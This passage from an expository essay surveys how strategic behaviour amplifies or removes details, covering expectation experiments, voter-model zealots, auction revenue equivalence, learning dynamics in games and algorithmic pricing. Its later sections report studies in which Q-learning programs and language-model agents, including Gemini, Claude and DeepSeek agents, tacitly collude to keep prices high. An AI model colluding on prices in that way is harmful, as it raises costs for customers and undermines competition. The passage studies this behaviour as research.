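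After 15 periods, when the average price had settled at about 25, the experimenters handed out new payoff tables with an equilibrium average of 12.5. Every student knew the others had the new tables too. If they had all worked out the new equilibrium and trusted one another to do the same, they would have moved to it at once.

| After the change | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Average price in the first period, relative to equilibrium | 6.6 above | 1.2 below |
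| Average expectation in the first period, relative to equilibrium | 8.0 above | 0.9 above |
| Students choosing exactly the equilibrium price in the first period | 23% | 67% |
| Periods in which average prices differed significantly from equilibrium | 8 | 0 |

Over 80% of choices in both versions were exactly the best reply to what the student expected the others to do. Students in the first version were slow to cut their prices because they expected the others to be slow.

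A very small difference in presentation shows the contrast more clearly. Some groups received payoff tables that gave earnings in money, so students had to divide by the price level to find their real earnings. Other groups received tables that listed real earnings directly. With complements, prices differed significantly from the new equilibrium for eight periods in the groups with money tables and for four in the others. With substitutes, prices did not differ significantly from equilibrium with either table.

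Some of these other groups had been at the equilibrium for at least ten periods when the experimenters restarted the game with earnings shown in money. Nothing else had changed. In the complements version, students now expected prices 4.6 above the equilibrium, and actual prices stayed significantly above it for three periods. In the substitutes version, students expected prices 2.2 above the equilibrium but compensated by choosing low ones, so the average price never differed significantly from the equilibrium.

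The formula treats q as a fixed property of the population, but Fehr and Tyran found that q probably depends on the game. They simulated groups in which some players always expected the previous period's average to repeat. With substitutes, the simulation fitted best when one player in four did this. With complements, it fitted best when all four did, from the second period after the change.

This is probably because the mistake is much easier to notice with substitutes. If all four players expect the old price level, each is wrong by about 2 with complements and by 22 to 24 with substitutes, where everyone cuts prices almost to the minimum at once. The students therefore seem to have changed how they reasoned depending on how much they would gain from it. A researcher who measured how people or programs form expectations in one setting could not assume that they would follow the same rule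 in another.

Part of the contrast may come from the design of the tables. *The Effects of Focal Points and the Strategic Environment* (2018) argues that some prices stood out more in one version's tables than in the other's. Changing these focal points reduced the initial difference between the two versions by 59%. By that estimate, less than half of the initial difference comes from whether the choices are complements or substitutes.

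Small differences can also matter when actions are strategic substitutes. In the minority game, where every player wants to avoid the crowd, letting players account for their own tiny effect on the result changed the volatility enormously.

### A single zealot

In the *voter model*, individuals on a grid hold one of two opinions. At each step, a randomly chosen individual copies a randomly chosen neighbour. Her expected new opinion is therefore the average of her neighbours' opinions. This corresponds to b = 1, at which even a tiny naive group has complete control, according to the formula.

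In *Does a single zealot affect an infinite group of voters?*, Mobilia added one biased individual to an infinite grid with no initial majority. This zealot copies its neighbours like everyone else, but it also occasionally returns to its favourite opinion unprompted. The zealot's effect depends on the grid's number of dimensions.

| Dimensions | Average opinion after a very long time | Approach to that state |
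|---|---|---|
| 1 | The zealot's, everywhere | The remaining gap shrinks as 1/√t |
| 2 | The zealot's, everywhere | The remaining gap shrinks as 1/ln t |
| 3 | Leans towards the zealot's by an amount proportional to 1/r, where r is the distance from the zealot | The remaining gap shrinks as 1/√t |

We can see why by tracing one person's opinion backwards. She copied it from a neighbour, who had copied it from another neighbour, and so on. This chain is a random walk across the grid. In one or two dimensions, a random walk is certain to reach any given site eventually, so every chain leads back to the zealot if it runs long enough. In three dimensions, a walk may never reach the zealot, so the zealot doesn't determine every opinion. In one of Mobilia's examples, a person about three sites from the zealot ends up sharing its opinion 51.7% of the time, hardly more than chance.

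In one and two dimensions, the strength of the zealot's bias makes almost no difference in the long run, as long as the bias is not zero. In renormalization terms, the strength of the bias is an irrelevant detail, although the presence of the zealot is relevant.

The zealot's influence can take a very long time to spread, however. On a two-dimensional grid, the average opinion of someone ten sites from the zealot has moved halfway towards the zealot's after roughly 40,000 updates per person, and three quarters of the way after roughly 400 million. In a simulation of ordinary length, the zealot could easily appear to have only local influence.

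Mobilia and colleagues later studied zealots, agents that never change their opinion. In *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (2007), they found that a few zealots on each side permanently prevent consensus, and that the share of zealots needed to keep either side's lead small approaches zero as the population grows. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) explains that the number of zealots determines the result, regardless of the number of voters.

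If everyone can copy everyone and each side has five zealots, the lead fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 0.30, whether there are a thousand voters or a million. A lead of that size is a 65 to 35 split. Ten individuals in a million have a negligible share of the direct influence, so a population can meet the earlier condition that no small group keeps a fixed share and still fluctuate this much.

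Voters are easy to influence because nothing restores a majority once it starts to shrink. The language-model agents that conformed strongly did restore their majorities, and overturning one often took ten or more stubborn agents per hundred. Although the voters are not strategic, a strategic player who knows that all the others copy at random can eventually win them over by refusing to copy.

### When strategy removes detail

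In other cases, details stop mattering because the components respond to them. In Fisher's argument about the sex ratio, parents do better by producing whichever sex is scarcer, and their response removes the effect of many differences between species.

Auctions are an example with deliberate reasoning. Suppose that people submit sealed bids for a painting and the highest bidder wins. In a *first-price* auction she pays her own bid, and in a *second-price* auction she pays the second-highest bid. The first kind looks better for the seller. But William Vickrey showed in 1961 that both bring in the same amount on average under certain conditions, and economists including Roger Myerson extended the result to a wide range of auctions in 1981. The result, called *revenue equivalence*, requires that:

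- each bidder knows what the item is worth to her, whatever the others know
- these values are independent draws from the same continuous distribution
- bidders care only about their average profit, so risk doesn't bother them
- everyone bids as the equilibrium requires, and the bidder with the highest value wins
- a bidder with the lowest possible value makes no profit on average

In the proof, a bidder wins with probability P(v) when the item is worth v to her. If her value rises by a penny and she bids as before, she gains an extra penny whenever she wins, so her average profit rises by P(v) pennies. Her bid was already the best one, so adjusting it slightly adds almost nothing. Her average profit therefore grows with v at the rate P(v) in every type of auction. Since the bidder with the highest value always wins, P(v) is the same in all of them, and so are the bidders' profits and the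 seller's revenue.

Suppose two bidders each have a value that is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £100. In a second-price auction, each does best to bid her full value, so the seller receives the lower value, which averages £33. In a first-price auction, each does best to bid half her value. The higher value averages £67 and the seller receives half of it, so the revenue again averages £33.

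The revenues are equal because the bidders anticipate one another. If one bidder naively bid her full value in both auctions and the other chose the best response, the second-price auction would still bring in £33 on average, but the first-price auction would bring in £54. The equality depends on the other conditions too. For example, bidders who dislike risk bid more in a first-price auction to improve their chances of winning, so it earns the seller more than a second-price auction.

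Revenue equivalence does not define a universality class in the technical sense because, as with the sex ratio, no coarse-graining takes place. But the result still holds after publication, since a bidder who reads the theorem was already making her best bid and has no reason to change it.

### Telling the cases apart

A researcher studying a population of programs can test whether strategic behaviour will amplify a difference or remove it, because she can edit the programs and run them again. She could start by replacing 5% of them with copies whose choices she has shifted by a known amount d. If the average moves by 0.05d, the programs are not responding to one another. A shift of 0.34d implies that b is about 0.9, and a shift of 0.03d implies that it is about −0.9. She should run the test in the market or game she wants to understand, since Fehr and Tyran's students seem to have reasoned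 differently in different games.

Next, she could keep the number of altered programs fixed while increasing the population from 100 to 200, 400 and 800. If the altered programs are an ordinary disturbance, their effect on the average should halve with each doubling. If the effect stays the same, they are acting like zealots. The runs have to be long enough for slow influence to spread, as the two-dimensional voter model shows.

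Neither of these experiments would show whether a regularity depends on the programs not knowing about it. To test that, she could tell the programs about the regularity, let them adapt, and measure it again. The stock-market predictors weakened after a similar disclosure, but revenue equivalence should hold. With language-model agents, she would also need to give a comparison group a false version of the regularity, because such agents may conform to whatever the prompt tells them to expect. The real regularity could then seem to survive disclosure only because the agents were following the prompt.

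## Learning algorithms in games: when the algorithm matters

The programs in such an experiment might also learn in different ways. One might forecast its rivals' next moves, while another repeats whatever moves have earned high payoffs. If changing the learning algorithm leaves the outcome of a game unchanged, the algorithm is an irrelevant detail, and a researcher can predict the outcome from the game alone. Studies of games with random payoffs suggest that this is partly true, but experiments with price-setting programs give less reason to expect it.

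### Best replies that go round in circles

In the game below, Ann chooses a row and Ben chooses a column. Each cell gives Ann's payoff, then Ben's.

| | Ben: red | Ben: blue | Ben: green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: red | 3, 0 | 0, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Ann: blue | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Ann: green | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

A *best reply* is the move that gives a player the highest payoff against a given move by the opponent. Suppose Ann and Ben take turns, each making the best reply to the other's last move. If Ann starts with red, Ben replies with blue, Ann switches to blue, Ben switches to red, and Ann goes back to red. They repeat this cycle for ever. If Ann starts with green, Ben also chooses green, and neither has a reason to switch.

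Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, call the arrangement of best replies in a payoff table its *best-reply structure*. They estimate how often play fails to settle as

F = c/(c + n)

where c is the number of moves per player that belong to cycles, and n is the number of fixed points, such as green–green. In this game F is 2/(2 + 1), or two thirds.

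To see whether F predicts anything about more realistic learners, they generated 1,000 games with random payoffs and 20 moves per player. They then ran six algorithms from 100 starting points in each game:

- *Reinforcement learning* makes a move more likely if it has paid better than the player has come to expect.
- *Fictitious play* makes the best reply to the mixture of moves the opponent has used so far.
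- *Replicator dynamics*, borrowed from biology, increases the share of moves that pay more than average.
- *Experience-weighted attraction* (EWA) gives every move a score based on what it would have earned, with less weight on older rounds.
- *Noisy EWA* updates the scores after seeing one move by the opponent, instead of the opponent's exact probabilities.
- *Level-2 EWA* predicts how an EWA opponent will change its play and responds to that.

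When games were grouped by their set of cycles and fixed points, F explained more than three quarters of the variation between groups in how often play failed to settle (R² above 0.75 for every algorithm).

The minimal model of learning here is players taking turns to make best replies, which ignores how much better the best reply is than the others. When Pangallo and colleagues changed the payoffs to 1 for best replies and 0 for everything else, the fit became almost perfect for all the algorithms except fictitious play. Some of the original misfit therefore came from near-ties, such as a payoff of 15 where the best reply earns 16. Fictitious play often settles on a mixture of moves, which players taking turns to make best replies cannot do. If Ann and Ben each chose red or blue with equal probability, either move would earn 1.5 on average and green only 1, so neither player could gain by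 changing.

This evidence for universality has limits. F predicts averages over many games, but the algorithms often behaved differently in the same game. Pangallo and colleagues found that, on average, convergence under one algorithm coincided with convergence under another only about 60% of the time. The six algorithms also aren't fully independent, since three are versions of EWA and replicator dynamics is what EWA becomes if players never forget.

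The same approach shows how common cycles are. The number of ways to form a cycle that uses k of each player's n moves is

[n!/(k!(n − k)!)]² × k!(k − 1)!

When each player has two moves, there are 16 possible arrangements of best replies, and the formula gives 2 that form a cycle, or one in eight. With 30 moves each and unrelated payoffs, 84% of games have at least one cycle. Cycles are more common when one player's gain tends to be the other's loss. With ten moves each and a correlation of −0.7 between the two players' payoffs, 97.3% of games have at least one. Real games are not random, however, and some familiar kinds, including those with strategic complements, have no cycles.

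### When learning becomes chaotic

Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, studied a version of EWA in random games with 50 moves per player. Each move i has a score Q_i, and the player chooses it with a probability proportional to exp(βQ_i). After each round,

new Q_i = (1 − α) × old Q_i + the average payoff of move i against the opponent's current mixture

α measures how quickly players forget, and β measures how strongly they respond to differences in score. The third parameter, Γ, is the correlation between the two players' payoffs.

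The probabilities settled in some of these games, while in others they followed a repeating cycle or varied chaotically, with tiny initial differences growing until long-range prediction was hopeless. Payoffs in the chaotic games changed in bursts separated by quiet periods, as prices do in financial markets. Play usually settled when players forgot quickly and the game was close to zero-sum (Γ near −1), and was usually unstable when players had long memories and their payoffs were unrelated to each other.

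When the number of moves is very large and learning is gradual, only Γ and the ratio α/β determine whether play is stable. A player who forgets half as fast builds up scores about twice as large, which has much the same effect as responding twice as strongly. The individual payoffs have no separate effect because there are so many of them, as with the table entries in the minority game. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016) finds that adding players makes complex behaviour more likely. It compares β/α to the Reynolds number, which engineers use to predict whether a fluid will flow smoothly or become turbulent.

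But α and β describe the algorithm, so even whether play settles depends partly on which algorithm the players use. This may explain why Galla and Farmer found nearly zero-sum games among the most stable, while Pangallo and colleagues found that competition made cycles more common. In Pangallo and colleagues' EWA simulations with 20 moves, β was about 4.5, so raising a move's score by one unit made it nearly 90 times as likely relative to the others. Galla and Farmer used a β of 0.01, at which the same rise makes it only 1% more likely. Players who respond that weakly, and forget before large differences in score build up, choose almost at random and hardly respond to each other, so their play settles.

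### Programs that learned to keep prices high

Economists have studied the effect of learning algorithms most closely in pricing. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known early experiment, in which two programs set prices for similar products. The *competitive price* is the one at which neither firm could earn more in a single period by changing its own price. The *monopoly price* maximises their joint profit. Each period, both programs simultaneously chose from 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price.

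The programs used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. Each kept a table with an estimate of future profit for every combination of the last two prices and its own next price, 15³ = 3,375 entries in all. After each period it revised the entry it had just used:

new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × (profit + δ × best estimate for the next period)

Here w is the speed of learning, and δ, normally 0.95, is the weight on future profit. The programs chose at random at first and experimented less over time. They had no information about demand and could not communicate.

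With typical settings, the programs' behaviour took about 850,000 periods to settle. Average profits then lay 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. If one program cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time before both gradually returned to high prices. Programs without memory can't punish a price cut, and they earned only modestly more than competitive profits. When Calvano and colleagues reduced the discount factor δ to 0.35, average profits fell to 16% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level.

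The best replies in such a market suggest a different outcome. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses a version with four firms, where making one unit costs 1, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. If three firms charge 2.05, the fourth earns most in that period by charging about 1.60. If all four do this, the best reply falls to 1.42, and repeating the step gives 1.35, 1.34 and finally 1.33. The best replies never cycle, so play should settle at the competitive price. Q-learning programs with no memory come close to that price, but those with memory settle at a much higher one. The payoff table covers only one period, so it leaves out how rivals will later respond to a price cut.

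### Changing the learning rule

Q-learning turned out to be a special case. The review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that Q-learning programs that keep experimenting often enough do not collude, and that there is little evidence that many firms use Q-learning to set prices. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) finds that high prices are more likely when a program can detect a rival's current price change and react to it. Its results suggest that randomly varying when programs update could reduce collusion.

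Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, compared seven learning algorithms in a harsher market, where all customers buy from the cheapest firm. They ran every pairing for ten million periods. One of the algorithms, UCB, chooses the price with the highest optimistic estimate of profit. Of the 21 pairings without UCB, 20 ended at competitive prices. Two UCB programs paired with each other kept prices 93% of the way from cost to the highest permitted price, but UCB ended at competitive prices against five of the other six algorithms.

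The one exception without UCB paired a form of fictitious play with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method. Each ended at competitive prices against a copy of itself, but together they stayed 46% of the way up. Testing each algorithm only against itself would not have revealed this. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) also supports the view that differences in pricing technology can increase collusion.

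PPO is also trained to maximise profit over time, but prices are low in most of its markets, so this objective isn't enough to keep prices high. The comparison with Calvano and colleagues is not exact, though, because a firm that slightly undercuts its rival wins every customer in this market but only some in theirs.

How long a market takes to settle also depends on the algorithm. Pairs of algorithms that used the rival's price to work out what every other price would have earned became competitive within 10,000 periods, while pairs that learned only from their own profits typically took about 600,000 to settle. A shop that changed its price every hour would need 68 years to go through that many periods, so its customers might never see the price the algorithm eventually settles on.

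### Firms that run different algorithms

Language models learn about a market much faster. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used agents built on DeepSeek-R1 and set their patience through the prompt. Two patient agents settled 22% above the competitive price. Pairing a patient agent with a short-sighted one reduced the gap to 10%, and giving one agent less access to past prices reduced it to 7%. Against a Q-learning program, the gap was 2% if the program had stopped learning and 8% if it was still adapting.

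Keppo and colleagues conclude that a mixture of algorithms disrupts collusion because Q-learning cannot interpret the language model's signals. But they looked for collusion within 1,000 periods, and Calvano and colleagues' programs needed hundreds of thousands to settle, so the Q-learning program may have had too little time to adapt. Two language models of different sizes still kept prices 21% above the competitive level, with the larger one leading and the smaller one following.

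In Lee's four-firm market, the agents ran on Gemini, Claude, GPT or DeepSeek, using each provider's cheapest version with minimum reasoning. They saw the last 20 periods of prices and their own sales and profits. Each combination of models played 20 runs of 200 periods. The profit index below is 0 at the competitive level and 1 at the monopoly level. For mixed markets, the third column gives the index expected from averaging the models' separate results.

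| Firms | Profit index | Average of single-model markets | Mean price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | – | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four Claude | 0.79 | – | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | – | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | – | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.56 | 16 |
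| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 1.55 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.41 | 5 |

The index for four GPT firms was negative because their prices usually drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying, not because the firms competed.

This market has no best-reply cycles, so one would expect prices to settle. They did in 102 of 120 runs without GPT, but in only 11 of 100 with it. The structure of a game therefore gives a reasonable first guess about whether play will settle, as it did for random games, but the guess can be wrong when an algorithm is unusual. The price depends much more on the algorithm. The average price ranges from 1.41 to 2.62 across the markets in the table, although they all have the same payoffs.

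One cause of the differences is the arbitrary opening price. Gemini agents opened at 3.00 and Claude agents at 2.50, in all 220 cases for each model. Prices then fell for about 30 periods, after which both models mostly stopped changing them. Lee argues that the opening price helped determine where the price stopped. Its effect should have faded if the models belonged to one universality class.

The evidence about mixing is weaker than it may appear from the table. Mixed markets as a whole were not significantly less collusive than single-model ones, and none of the differences for two-model markets remains significant after correction for the number of tests. The evidence is better for the market with one agent of each model, which fell short of the average by almost the same amount in two separate batches of runs. The models were all small and were tested with a single prompt, and larger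 models might rank quite differently.

The firm that keeps the price up can profit less than its rival. In the markets shared by Gemini and DeepSeek, Gemini charged an average of 1.85 and DeepSeek 1.79. This small difference gave DeepSeek firms a profit index of 0.87, against 0.59 for Gemini. When a rival undercut a Gemini agent after the first 30 periods, the agent lowered its price in the next period only 22% of the time, so DeepSeek could keep its advantage.

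Four firms are too few for much averaging, so we can't tell from these experiments whether the same differences would matter among thousands of sellers. Keppo and colleagues tested up to five patient agents, all using the same model. Prices were 36% above the competitive level with three agents, 11% with four and 3% with five.

### One model, two kinds of behaviour

When a language model sets prices, the algorithm depends on how the model is deployed as well as which model it is. Bichler and colleagues deployed language models in two main ways. In one, the agent saw the full recent history, including its rival's prices, and chose a price every period. In the other, it saw only a summary of its own results and assigned probabilities to a range of prices, and those probabilities then applied for 25 or 50 periods. In the market where the cheapest firm gets every customer, two agents of the first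 kind kept prices high and left customers with 15% of the gains from trade. Two agents of the second kind competed, and customers kept 95%.

Experiments in a market with differentiated products changed one feature at a time to find the cause. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price made little difference. Hiding the rival's price, or replacing the full history with a summary, roughly halved how far prices rose above the competitive level. Runs varied widely, and there were only five per version, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

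Hiding rivals' prices from pricing agents does not always restore competition. In one run, Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that saw everything with one that saw only a summary of its own results. The first repeatedly returned to a high price, and the second learned from its own sales that it could charge nearly as much. The second agent earned 71% of the profit over the last 100 periods.

They also found a simple rule that imitates the agents that used summaries and updated every 25 periods. The rule keeps much of its previous mixture of prices, favours those that have recently made money, and seldom tries higher ones. In simulations against the same opponents, it came closer to the agents' final prices than any other rule they tested. It explains why two such agents drive prices down, and why one of them can undercut a slower learning program. But it does not explain why the agents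 that saw their rivals' prices kept prices high, so a minimal model that works for a language model in one deployment can fail in another.
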